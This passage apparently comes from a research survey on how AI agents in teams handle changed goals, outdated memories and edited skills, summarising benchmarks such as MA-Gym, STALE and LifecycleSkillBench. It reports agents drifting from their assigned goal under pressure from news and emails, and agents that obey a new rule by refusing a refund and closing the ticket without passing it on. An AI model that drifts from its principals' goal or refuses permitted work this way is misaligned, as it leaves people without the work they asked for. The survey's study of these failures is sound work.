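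Joint-intention theory assumes that everyone means the same thing by the goal p. These three people could have agreed to analyse the same data while each had a different goal, and a question loop can reveal this before an agent writes any code. But much of the argument that led the team to an answer took place around the screen and never reached the specification. Specialists also often handed agent-written code to one another without the reasons for it.

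The second team, which did machine-learning research, planned its work through quarterly objectives, two-week sprints and weekly meetings. Between meetings, members thought they were pursuing the same objective but interpreted its priorities, success criteria or next steps slightly differently, and they often didn't notice until they next met. Agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow. The members didn't break Cohen and Levesque's rule, which applies when someone discovers that the goal has changed, not when someone has misunderstood it from the start and doesn't know there is anything to tell.

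The third case is the Microsoft researchers' own repository, whose goal files fell behind the group's thinking. In one example, the group wrote a goal file for a meeting with an engineering stakeholder, and an agent used it to draft a plan. The file was current that day and would probably be historical soon after the meeting, but its text would stay the same. Lindley and colleagues suggest that systems should help people and agents judge a goal's status, such as whether it is current, whether later work has superseded it and whether everyone accepts it.

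They recommend that teams check their goals before an action that would be hard to undo or would spread a mistake to others, rather than check every goal all the time, since checking also takes effort. This is close to STEAM's rule, under which a message is justified if miscoordination would do serious harm, even if the others probably know already.

The evidence comes from four people in the scientific team, seven in the machine-learning team and the researchers' own experience. The researchers used AI tools to help analyse the interviews, and nobody has yet tested the resulting framework on a new team. The study describes how a team's shared goals could plausibly diverge, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show how much question loops improve a team's work.

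### A manager agent with changing priorities

A goal can also change without anybody replacing it, when one of its aims becomes more important than another. Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, built a simulator called MA-Gym to study agents that manage whole projects. Its 20 projects include a product recall, a marketing campaign and a university accreditation. In each one, a manager agent divides the project into tasks, assigns them to AI and simulated human workers, and can message the workers and the stakeholder who wants the result.

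Each stakeholder weights aims such as speed, quality and compliance. In the standard pattern, speed matters most at first, then quality after about 35 of the 100 steps, then compliance after about 70. The manager may not be able to see these weights and may have to ask about them.

MA-Gym measures how well work fits the stakeholder's priorities by multiplying the score for each aim by that aim's weight and adding the results. Suppose a project scores 0.9 for speed, 0.5 for quality and 0.3 for compliance. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the total is 0.54 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.70. If the stakeholder swaps the weights for speed and compliance, the total for the same work falls to 0.18 + 0.10 + 0.18 = 0.46 because it fits the new priorities less well.

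Masters and colleagues tried three kinds of manager based on GPT-5 and ran each project five times. Both scores go from 0 to 1:

| How the manager worked | Deliverables completed | Constraints followed |
|---|---|---|
| Took random types of action | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Reasoned before each action | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Assigned every task at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

The manager that completed the most deliverables made all its decisions before any priority changed, so it could not have responded to the changes. It did well partly because it avoided delays. The manager that reasoned at every step often had to wait for human tasks to finish and was slower in 16 of the 20 projects. The deliverables score also uses a fixed list for each project, so a manager could ignore every new priority and still score well.

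GPT-5, which reasons better than GPT-4.1, split tasks into smaller ones 14 times as often and completed more of the deliverables, but Masters and colleagues found no improvement in adapting to the stakeholder's preferences. GPT-5 sent about two messages per project, including those to workers. GPT-4.1 sent more than twice as many and matched the stakeholder's priorities about equally well, so sending more messages was evidently not enough.

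MA-Gym does not separately score what a manager does just after a change, so the low scores could come from managers that missed the new priorities or from managers that noticed them but planned badly. Language models also graded much of the work.

### Agents that hear about the change

Other experiments test how agents handle a change of goal during a task. In the simplest case, the user tells the agent about the change. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) interrupted agents about 60% of the way through 165 tasks on websites such as a shop and a forum. The user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail, and the agent had to meet the final request.

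When the user added a requirement mid-task, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, completed 91 of the 165 tasks. Without the message adding that requirement, it met the full request in only 22, so it clearly used the new information. Mistral Large 3 completed 36 with the message and 14 without. Most successes came within about ten actions of the message, and further actions helped little. Agents that failed often used many more tokens before failing, apparently replanning without making progress.

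This comparison doesn't show how many failures the change caused, because some tasks may have been too hard for the models even if they had received the whole request at the start.

An agent can also acknowledge a new goal without achieving it. Rana, Man and colleagues (2025), in *AgentChangeBench*, had simulated customers of a bank, an airline and a shop move from one request to another during a conversation. They counted a change as recovered if the agent acknowledged the new goal and did not pass the customer to a person. A separate score covered the agent's actions, communication and adherence to policy. These are the results for the newly written airline and shop tasks:

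| Model | Airline: changes recovered | Airline: overall score | Shop: changes recovered | Shop: overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.2% | 59.5% | 88.0% | 50.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.2% | 69.9% | 89.5% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.6% | 40.0% | 53.5% | 51.3% |

On the airline tasks, GPT-4o acknowledged more of the changes than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but had a lower overall score. Gemini 2.5 Flash often kept following the old plan for several turns. A reply such as "Understood, I'll do that instead" is therefore weak evidence that an agent has changed what it is doing, and a team should check the agent's next few actions.

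### Agents whose instructions change silently

In both of these tests, the person with the new goal was talking to the agent. In a team, somebody may instead edit the agent's standing instructions during a task. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that managed an investment fund. For 15 steps, the goal in the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of its context window, was to maximise profit. The researchers then rewrote the prompt so that the goal was to minimise carbon emissions, and the agent continued for another 10 steps. No message announced the change, and the record of the agent's earlier trades stayed in its context window.

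Each stock in the simulation served either profit or low emissions, so agents could not compromise between the two goals. The researchers counted an agent as having switched if its investments over the last 10 steps averaged more than about 80% alignment with the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably and immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting usually switched.

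The models that failed may not have registered the new prompt, or they may have given more weight to the long record of trades made for profit. Starting a new session after a change of goal would remove that record, so it is a sensible precaution. Announcing the change in the conversation might also help. In another test, the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed a user message that called for low emissions, even though its system prompt called for profit. But that test had no long history, so it doesn't show whether an announcement would have overcome one.

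An agent that readily follows the latest message may accept a new goal from someone with no authority to set it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini kept to the system prompt in every run of that test, but switched goals when the researchers rewrote the prompt. A team would want both behaviors if only certain people can edit the agent's instructions.

### Work left over from the old goal

A team may know in advance that its goal will change. In a further experiment, the system prompt told the agents to reduce emissions until the fund passed a certain threshold and then to maximise profit. Newer models consistently recognised when the goal had changed, but some had trouble acting on the change. Menon and colleagues made the task harder by having a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, do the first part and continue for 10 steps after the goal should have changed. When newer models took over after a long first phase,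 most named the right goal and invested new money accordingly. But they did not sell the stocks the fund had bought for the old goal, although their instructions required them to use the whole budget. Only GPT-5.1 consistently moved all the fund's investments to the new goal within 10 steps.

The shop's agent could make the same mistake. After the voucher campaign ends, it might stop offering vouchers to new customers but leave 200 scheduled voucher emails in the queue. A message about a new goal should therefore also deal with unfinished work:

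```
From today: the voucher campaign for late parcels is over.
Reason: fraudulent claims. Reducing these losses now comes first.
Already promised: honour vouchers that customers have received.
Not yet sent: cancel all scheduled voucher emails.
Still in force: the normal refund rules.
Decided by: refunds lead. Ask her about unclear cases.
```

Stating such details can affect how well a model follows a goal. In one comparison, Menon and colleagues removed from the prompt the requirement to use the whole budget, including stocks the fund already held. GPT-5 mini went from following the goal consistently to struggling to follow it fully, while the other models changed much less.

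The problem also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room where agents sorted a queue of patients, most models fully recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Reordering a queue may be easier than rebuilding a portfolio because it involves fewer tools and choices. All the models in these experiments on changed goals are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so a team should test its own agent before relying on these comparisons.

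### Drift when nobody has changed the goal

Agents can also move away from a goal that is still in force. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, introduced an investment simulation to study this "goal drift". Their agents read news stories and emails that favoured the opposite goal but did not instruct them to adopt it. They measured drift as the fall in the share of the budget that an agent invested in line with its goal. For example, a fall from 80% without this material to 60% with it would be a drift of 0.2.

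All four models tested drifted to some extent. When the system prompt simply gave maximising profit as the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Drift fell significantly when the prompt described this as the agent's only goal and included an instruction to ignore emissions.

Newer models resist this pressure much better. In Menon and colleagues' version, which used a strongly worded prompt, every model except GPT-4o mini kept almost perfectly to its goal for 30 steps. But several drifted when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted from its goal. Agents in a team often take over half-finished work, and the record they receive may include many actions that served the wrong goal.

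A strongly worded goal may help an agent resist distractions, but it may also lead the agent to overlook a real reason to stop. If the shop tells its agent that winning customers back is its "one and only goal", the agent may carry on through a wave of fraud. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers still have no standard way to tell acceptable adaptation from goal drift. An agent that changes its priorities may be responding properly to new intelligence or may have misread its commander's intent, and its actions may be the same in either case.

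STEAM avoided much of this difficulty because people had listed the conditions that would end each plan. A team can state such conditions in words when it gives a language-model agent a goal. The shop could have written, "Send vouchers until every affected customer has one. Stop and tell the refunds lead if more than 5% of claims look fraudulent." The agent would then have a reason to stop that the team had approved in advance.

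## Detecting that stored knowledge is out of date

The shop's message about the voucher campaign named the goal that it ended. Most changes reach an agent less explicitly. When Ana left the refunds desk, the only sign of it in the team's chat may have been an invitation to her farewell lunch. An agent would have to infer from that invitation that the handbook page about refunds was now wrong.

### Why a search may return the old version

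New statements rarely mention the older ones they cancel. Both stay in the store, and a search ranks them by how well they match the query, not by which one is true now. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 468 real facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for. The store contained every version of each fact. For questions about the current version, a search by meaning put an outdated one first 53% of the time, and a keyword search 59% of the time.

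The old version may match a question better than newer information does. For example, the question "Who approves a $350 refund?" shares three words with a page headed "Who approves each refund" and none with the chat message "Ana starts in purchasing on Monday".

Facts go out of date in different ways, which leave an agent with different work to do:

| How the fact lapses | What the shop's records might contain | What the agent has to do |
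|---|---|---|
| Announced replacement | "From Monday, Dana approves large refunds instead of Ana." | Find every entry that names Ana as the approver |
| Implied replacement | "Ana starts in purchasing on Monday." | Infer that she no longer approves refunds |
| Expiry date | "Ana approves large refunds until 30 June." | Compare the date with today's |

An expiry date is easy to overlook because no new message arrives when it passes, and the stored entry doesn't change. In a small check with 17 questions of each kind, Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, found that the memory system Mem0 answered 59% of questions correctly when a fact had been plainly replaced, 41% when the replacement was implied, and 35% when a stated period had ended. It did worst, at 24%, when a fact had changed and then changed back, as it would if Ana returned to refunds after three months.

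### STALE's test of implied changes

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) focuses on implied changes, where a later statement makes an earlier one untrue without explicitly contradicting it. Its test has 400 scenarios with three questions each. For each scenario, one model wrote a statement by an invented user, and another wrote the later statement that made it untrue. The researchers reviewed and edited the pairs, then hid each pair in a history of 50 conversations, most of them about other things. A typical history was about 150,000 tokens long.

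In one scenario, the user loves cycling ten miles to the office every day. Later, the user complains that a leg cast has to stay on for at least six more weeks. The three questions test different abilities:

- **Noticing the change:** does the user still commute by bike?
- **Rejecting an outdated assumption:** since the user enjoys the daily ride, can you recommend a new scenic route for tomorrow?
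- **Acting on the change:** I have a meeting at the office tomorrow morning, so what is the best way to get there?

In half of the scenarios, the later statement concerns the same fact as the first, as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a flat in Portland. In the other half, it concerns something on which the first fact depends, as the cast does. Each pair of figures gives the score for direct changes, then for indirect ones:

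| System | Noticed | Rejected the assumption | Acted on it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% / 25% | 1.5% / 1.5% | 42% / 23.5% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
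| LightMem, a memory system using GPT-4o mini | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMEM, the researchers' remedy, using GPT-4o mini | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Four other models scored between 2.6% and 14.6% overall, and four other memory systems between 5.1% and 8.3%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 92% of the direct changes when asked about them, but in 70% of the same scenarios it went along with a request that assumed the old information was still true. Such an agent might correctly answer that Ana no longer approves refunds, then draft a note requesting her approval when asked to. This is a problem in practice because a colleague who hasn't heard about the change will ask for the note.

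When a new statement arrived, the memory system LightMem compared it with three similar stored entries. The outdated statement was among these in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem judged that only 3.3% of those outdated statements needed an update. It later retrieved the new statement for 77.5% of the questions about outdated assumptions, but answered 99% of those questions incorrectly.

A model graded the answers, and it agreed with human graders on 95.8% of a sample. The scenarios are more open to doubt than the grading. In one, a user who was used to life in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the agent is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives there. A careful person might suspect that the user is on holiday, so some of the low scores for indirect changes may reflect reasonable caution. The models tested are also older than Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2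 Astra. Newer models would probably score higher, since the stronger models in the test did far better than the weaker ones.

STALE covers facts about individual users, so applying it to teams is an inference. In both Ana's move and the leg cast example, a change in one fact undermines another that nobody mentions. But a team has more people who might announce the change or repeat the old rule.

### How CUPMEM retires old facts

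CUPMEM does most of its processing when new information arrives. A model extracts what has changed, then looks for old entries in the same category and in others that the change could affect. For example, news about a user's health leads to a check of entries about transport. The model then decides whether to keep, replace or retire each entry. If an old entry is no longer safe to use but nothing has replaced it, CUPMEM marks the current value as unknown. For the shop, the refund approver should be marked "unknown" between Ana's departure and Dana's appointment.

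CUPMEM checks each question's assumptions against these decisions, which explains its large improvement in rejecting outdated assumptions. It is weaker at acting on a change, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better at this without any memory system. CUPMEM also relies on a fixed list of categories for personal facts, such as health and commuting. A team would need its own list and would have to predict which categories affect one another.

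*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) proposes checking an agent's draft before the agent sends it. The system lists what the draft assumes and marks each assumption as valid, stale or unknown. For example, the draft reply "I've passed your refund to Ana" assumes that Ana approves refunds, even though the customer never mentioned her.

### When the agent has both versions

A search may return both the old rule and the new one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, using numbered lists of facts from the MemoryAgentBench benchmark, in which a higher number means a newer fact. Many of the newer facts are deliberately false. A list might first give Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and later give Thomas Kyd, who then counts as the right answer.

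On the shorter list, the search found the newest statement every time, but Qwen2.5 7B answered only 45% of questions correctly when the search returned up to 64 tokens of text, and 32% when it returned up to 512. To isolate the effect of old facts, the researchers supplied four statements for each of 74 questions. Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B both answered every question correctly when given the newest fact and three unrelated statements. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the old version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and 87.8% for Qwen3. Every new mistake repeated the old fact, although the models had been told that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones.

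The old facts were often true in the real world, so the models may have relied on what they had learned in training. The shop might see a smaller effect, because no model learned in training that Ana approves refunds. Both models are also small. Qwen3's much smaller drop suggests that the choice of model matters.

Ordinary software can choose between versions of a stored fact. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, had GPT-4o mini list every retrieved statement that could answer the question, then had fixed code pick the one with the highest number. Average accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 67.2% when the model answered directly from the same statements. When the model did both the listing and the picking, accuracy was 76.0%, so most of the gain came from separating the two steps. A fixed rule is still easier for a team to test than a model's choice.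 On 45 questions about long chat histories, the method showed no advantage, with 26 correct answers against 29 for answering directly.

Some of the benchmark's official answers also depend on statements that later ones in the list had replaced. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) applied the rule "the newest statement wins" to all the questions and got 80.25% right. Of the questions it got wrong, 67 had official answers of this kind. These made up a third of the multi-step questions on the longest list, so a low score there doesn't necessarily mean that a system used old facts.

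### Showing dates and removing old versions

Murshed compared several remedies on the same 468 facts. In each case, Qwen2.5 14B answered from up to five retrieved statements, either with or without the year beside each one:

| What the memory does | Current version ranked first | Right answer, no years | Right answer, with years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 46.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Keeps everything, ranks the newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
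| Overwrites the old version if the full name matches | 97.2% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

Ranking the newer statement first made one model's answers worse. The old version was still in the context window, and without years the model couldn't identify the current one. The same change helped GLM-4.6 slightly. Showing the year solved nearly all of the problem for both models without deleting anything, so it is the easiest remedy to try first.

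But every statement in this test had a correct year, and the newest one was always in force. The shop's abandoned draft with a $300 limit may be newer than the chat message that set the limit at $500. A validity period, which gives the dates when a rule applies, is more useful here than the date of writing because only the $500 limit would have a start date.

Overwriting works only if the software recognises that two statements describe the same fact. With full names, simple text matching was enough, and the current version ranked first for 97.2% of questions. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", that fell to 16.9%. A tool that also matched similar spellings reached 71.4%, and 83.1% when it processed the question in the same way. A team chat would be harder still, since it may refer to the same person as "Ana", "the refunds lead" or "her". Murshed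 did not test pronouns.

A memory product may mark a fact as outdated and still return it. Murshed found that Graphiti, which stores memories as a graph, correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid, but its standard search ignored the marks. The current fact came first in the results for 34.7% of questions, and for 83.3% once Murshed ranked valid facts first. An older release of Mem0 checked whether a new memory should replace an old one, but a later release dropped this step. A team can test its own system by changing a fact and then asking about it.

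Deleting old facts is riskier because the software may delete current ones by mistake. Vinayaka labelled stored facts as current or outdated, deliberately made some labels wrong, and had the software drop those labelled outdated. With perfect labels, three models gained 19 to 23 percentage points over using the unlabelled facts. With the least reliable labels, they lost about 18 points. At an error rate of 20%, Claude Haiku 4.5 still gained 18 points if the errors left outdated facts in place, but only 5 if they removed current ones.

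Keeping every fact and adding labels can do as much harm as deleting facts. With GPT-4o mini and labels that were right about 61% of the time, labelling scored 12 points below keeping the facts unlabelled, and deletion scored 10 points below. A wrong "outdated" label on the $500 limit could mislead an agent almost as badly as losing the rule. Vinayaka therefore recommends that a team test its software on questions with known answers before letting it delete facts, and otherwise keep the facts without labels.

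Overwriting also erases the old rule, which the shop may need when a customer disputes a past decision. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, found that a system that rewrote memories in place answered 42% of questions about the past, while one that marked old memories and kept them answered every question.

A team can leave conflicting records unresolved until an agent needs the fact, but the agent then has to resolve the conflict again for every question. *MoM* (2026) describes a test in which two reports gave different locations for an object and a later check showed which was right. A system that stored the outcome of the check answered 97.9% of later questions correctly, while one that kept the raw reports and worked out the answer each time answered 57.1% correctly. It therefore makes sense to resolve a conflict once when it concerns a rule that many agents use.

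### Truth maintenance

Implied changes were a problem for artificial intelligence long before language models. In 1979, Jon Doyle published a design for a truth maintenance system, a separate module that keeps track of what a program believes and why. In *Truth Maintenance* (1990), a survey of the work that followed, McAllester considers this separation more important than any particular mechanism.

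Each belief in such a system is either a premise or has a justification, which lists the beliefs it follows from. In simplified form, the shop's beliefs before Ana's move might look like this:

```
A. Ana is the refunds lead.                       premise
B. The refunds lead approves refunds above $200.  premise
C. Ana approves refunds above $200.               from A and B
D. The $350 refund should go to Ana.              from C
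E. Ana is on the fraud committee.                 premise
F. Ana gets the weekly fraud report.              from A, or from E
```

When Ana changes jobs, the shop withdraws A. The system follows the links and finds that C and D have each lost their only justification. It keeps F because E still supports it. A keyword search for "Ana" would return nearly all of these lines without showing which ones were no longer justified.

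The system can also follow the links backwards. If Ana replies that the $350 refund is not hers to approve, it can trace the contradiction to A and B. It can't tell which of them is wrong (Ana may have moved, or the rule may have changed), but a person has less to check.

Following links in this way takes little computation. McAllester describes a standard method whose running time grows only in proportion to the total size of the rules. Johan de Kleer's later version works out in advance every minimal set of premises that would support each belief. It can answer some questions faster, but the number of sets can grow exponentially.

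These methods need separate beliefs with recorded justifications, and a handbook or chat archive provides neither. One paragraph may contain several beliefs, and two messages may state the same belief in different words. The missing justifications are the bigger problem, since a page with the line "Send large refunds to Ana" doesn't record that she got this task because of her job. Many everyday links between facts also have exceptions. For example, Ana might move to purchasing but keep approving refunds for another month.

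PACMI applies truth maintenance to agents' memories. When new evidence replaces an entry, it follows links to the entries that depend on it and marks them as needing verification or as useful only for history. On 300 questions, PACMI made 3 mistakes, against 29 for the best alternative. Most of this advantage came from checking the questions for outdated assumptions. Without following links, PACMI made 11 mistakes, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, so the model usually received the relevant ones anyway. More importantly, people had supplied the links, and Wang and colleagues describe finding such links in ordinary text as an unsolved problem.

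Models can suggest links between a later statement and an earlier one it might undermine. In *TRACE* (2026), one step proposes these pairs and a second checks each pair against the original records. For example, a confirmed change of destination cancels a recommendation for the old destination, but a general chat about trains does not cancel an itinerary. Both steps rely on a model's judgement, so the system can miss links.

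It is easier to record a reason when someone makes the decision than to reconstruct it later. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) reports that an agent that stored what each of its verdicts rested on was nearly as safe as one that rechecked everything, with 37% fewer checks. This held only as far as the agent had written the reasons down. The shop could do the same with one extra line in each entry:

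```
Rule: Ana approves refunds above $200.
Rests on: Ana is the refunds lead (staff list).
Valid from: 1 March
Check again: when the refunds lead changes, or on 1 September
```

When an employee moves to purchasing, whoever updates the staff list can search for every entry that depends on the employee's old role, so an agent doesn't have to infer the move from an invitation to a farewell lunch.

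## Revising a procedure without breaking others

After the fraudulent voucher claims, the online shop also decides that, from Wednesday, its agent may refund only up to $300 without approval, instead of $500. The refunds lead announces the change, so nobody has to infer it, but someone has to edit the agent's refund skill.

Yuan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Under Change*, describe three ways in which such an edit can fail. In the shop, they might look like this:

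1. The edit changes the wrong place. The skill also says that the courier pays up to $500 for a lost parcel, and someone who replaces every "$500" with "$300" lowers the shop's own claims against the courier.
2. The edit misses parts that depend on the rule. The rule now gives $300, but an example further down still shows the agent paying $450, and the agent may follow the example.
3. The agent obeys the new rule but no longer finishes the task. It declines to pay $450 and closes the ticket without sending the request to the refunds lead.

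The courier mistake is a regression, a change made for one purpose that breaks behaviour that used to work. Regressions are common when agents maintain software. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports on coding agents that worked through chains of requests on 140 projects. In 44% of the chains that failed, the first failure came when the agent carried out the request but broke something else. This was the most common first failure for every model. Tests of existing behaviour caught 1,251 regressions, and 1,111 of these broke something the agent had built for an earlier request, in a conversation it could no longer access.

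People can also edit the wrong place because they haven't worked out why the agent made a mistake. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) describes a system that looks for the cause of an agent's failures before it edits the agent's rules. In 43.8% of cases the rule was missing, and in 43.6% the agent hadn't followed an existing rule. When the agent hasn't followed a rule, the system keeps the existing rule unchanged and adds a more specific one.

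### Affected and protected tasks

Yuan and colleagues built a benchmark, LifecycleSkillBench, around changes that force a team to edit a skill, such as a new policy or a renamed tool setting. Each change comes with affected tasks, which need new behaviour, and protected tasks, whose requirements stay the same. For the shop, a $450 refund is an affected task and an $80 refund is a protected one.

After an update, four measures each get a 1 or a 0:

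- **R** (recovery) is 1 if the agent completes every affected task.
- **K** (retention) is 1 if it still completes every protected task.
- **B** (behaviour) is 1 if it keeps to all the rules that apply to these tasks.
- **X** (delivery) is 1 if it produces every required output.

The joint result is their product:

**J = R × K × B × X**

J is 1 only if all four are 1. Suppose the shop counts a refund as complete when the customer gets the money, and also requires an email that tells the customer what was decided. Five different edits might have these results:

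| What the agent does after the edit | R | K | B | X | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the $450 without approval | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Refuses the $450 and closes the ticket | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gets approval for the $450, but stops paying the $80 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Handles both refunds correctly, but sends no emails | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Handles both refunds correctly and sends the emails | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

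Each of the four measures averages 80% over these edits, but only 20% of the edits are usable. The benchmark counts a check with an unknown result as a failure. If the team rejects a bad edit and keeps the old skill, nothing gets worse, but J is still 0 because the affected task doesn't work.

The result in the second row of the table is common in practice. Yuan and colleagues tested customer-service agents on tasks affected by a policy change. With the updated policy, agents attempted no forbidden action in 28 of 44 runs, but they completed the task in only 10 of those 28. For example, if an airline reduces its limit from five passengers per booking to one, an agent can comply by refusing a family of three, but it should make three separate bookings if the airline allows that. The test compared agents with old and new policies, not different ways of editing a policy, and its monitor checked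 only for certain forbidden actions.

The benchmark specifies 385 changes, but Yuan and colleagues had run and checked only 19 conditions, 12 of them changes to tools. On those 12, the scoring caught all 48 faults that they had deliberately introduced into protected tasks and flagged none of the 48 matching runs without a fault.

### Following a change to everything that depends on it

Yuan and colleagues' method for making the edit is called CoordinateClosure. A "coordinate" is a label for the kind of requirement that has changed: a fact, a tool's interface, a condition for running and delivering the work, or a policy. The method has six steps:

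1. A model reads the notice of the change and the relevant part of the skill.
2. It labels the change and proposes a small edit, giving the location, the old text and the new text. It must leave protected locations alone.
3. Software follows a list of dependencies to find other parts that may need to change.
4. Software checks those parts against the stated requirements. If a check fails, the model learns where and why, and may try again a limited number of times.
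5. The agent performs affected and protected tasks with the edited skill.
6. The software adopts the edit only if all the checks pass. If one fails or its result is unknown, the old version stays in use.

The third step calculates the dependency closure, which is the set of edited parts plus everything that depends on them, directly or through other parts. If C is the set of edited parts and D is the list of dependencies, then:

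**Closure(C) = C ∪ {v : some u in C leads to v in D}**

The shop's skill might contain these parts:

A team might have a rule that refunds above $500 go to the refunds lead. Its agent pays refunds by calling `pay_refund(order, amount)`, and it has the example "$450, voucher declined: pay the refund." An output check rejects any unapproved payment above $500. Under a separate rule, the courier pays up to $500 for a lost parcel.

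Dependencies:  rule -> tool call
               rule -> example
               tool call -> output check
```

The edit starts with C = {rule}. The rule leads to the tool call and the example, and the tool call leads to the output check. Nothing else follows, so the closure is {rule, tool call, example, output check}. The courier rule is outside it and stays protected, even though it contains the same number.

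Everything in the closure needs checking. The example and the output check have to change, but the tool call contains no limit, so it stays as it is. Someone who checked only the parts directly linked to the rule would have missed the output check, and the shop's software would have kept letting through unapproved payments of $450.

Like a truth maintenance system, this method depends on recorded links. If nobody has recorded that the example depends on the rule, the closure leaves the example out. Running the tasks in the fifth step may still reveal the mistake if one of them involves an amount between $300 and $500.

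### How well the edits worked

Yuan and colleagues first tested whether labelling edits helps. Two models, Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5.2, each maintained a stored skill through four sequences of 16 steps. This gave 64 states of the skill to check, 12 of which software had restored from an earlier version without using the model. The models wrote either generic edits or edits with coordinates:

| Correct states | Generic edits | Edits with coordinates |
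|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus, before repair | 44 of 64 | 63 of 64 |
| GLM-5.2, before repair | 49 of 64 | 55 of 64 |
| Either model, after repair | 64 of 64 | 64 of 64 |

Coordinates reduced the number of repairs needed but did not improve the final result. Some of the gain came from format, because the software failed to read 11 of Qwen's generic edits but only one of its labelled edits. For GLM-5.2, eight states passed only with generic edits, so coordinates were not always better.

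A second experiment compared the full method with having Qwen rewrite the whole stored skill at every step. The full method kept all 64 states correct, while rewriting kept 56 correct. The full method also used 95.6% fewer tokens (42,225 instead of 958,833). All eight failures came from one rewrite that got a field wrong at step 8 of a sequence, and every later version copied the mistake through step 15. The mistake was also in a saved version, so rolling back to that version restored it.

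The saving comes from the full method as a whole. It gave the model only the current change and restored old versions without calling the model, while the rewriting model had to read and reproduce everything 64 times. On small workflows, the advantage disappeared. Complete rewriting was right the first time in all 16 cases, while edits with coordinates were right the first time in 6 and used nearly twice as many tokens once repairs were included. If a skill fits on one page, a team may as well let the model rewrite the whole page.

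All of these were development experiments, in which Yuan and colleagues could see the test material while they refined the method. The 64 states are not independent trials, because they come from four sequences in which each step builds on the last. The score measures whether the stored text was correct, not whether J was 1 on complete tasks. The notices were also so exact (for example, "The limit is now $300") that an ordinary program could work out every correct state without a model. The experiments do not show how well the method would handle a vaguer notice, such as "be more careful with refunds".

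### Regression tests for a skill

Software developers guard against regressions by rerunning old tests after each change. Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regression-Test*, do the same for skills that agents revise as they gain experience. A model writes about eight tests for each skill from records of its past use. There are three kinds, shown here with examples from the shop:

- Outcome tests check the result. A customer who is owed $80 gets $80.
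- Trace tests check the steps. The agent looks up the order before it pays. If an edit removed this step, most outcome tests would still pass, because most customers tell the truth about their orders.
- Negative tests rule out something that has gone wrong before, such as paying for the same order twice.

When a model proposes an edit, the software runs the tests and adopts the edit if they all pass. If more than half of the tests fail on points marked as critical, it rejects the edit immediately. Otherwise, the model gets up to three attempts to repair it.

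Yi and colleagues added the tests to four systems that revise skills and tried each on three benchmarks. With the tests, accuracy was 8.3 to 11.4 percentage points higher on old tasks and 0.8 to 1.5 points lower on new ones. In one combination of system and benchmark, ordinary revision had lowered accuracy on old tasks by 18.7 points, and the tests reduced this loss to 7.3 points. The tests increased the cost by about 14%.

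Keeping the tests fixed while the model repairs its edit helps protect performance on old tasks. Of the repaired versions that the software accepted, 9% worsened performance on old tasks when the tests were fixed, compared with 24% when the model wrote new tests to suit each edit.

But a changed rule makes some old tests wrong. If the shop has a test in which the agent pays a $450 refund without asking, that test will block the correct edit. Yi and colleagues found a similar problem when they planted mistakes in the records the tests came from. The tests blocked 31% of correct fixes, but only 8% once the software could retire a test that contradicted a known right answer. Yuan and colleagues' two groups of tasks suggest that, before anyone edits the skill, the team should rewrite the tests for affected tasks to match the new rule and leave the tests for protected tasks alone.

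Tests mainly protect the tasks they cover. In Yi and colleagues' study, performance on a task that resembled one of the tests fell after 4% of accepted edits, while performance on other tasks fell after 18%. A high pass rate doesn't reveal gaps in coverage, because success at a task doesn't show which of a skill's instructions the agent used (*Skill Coverage*, 2026).

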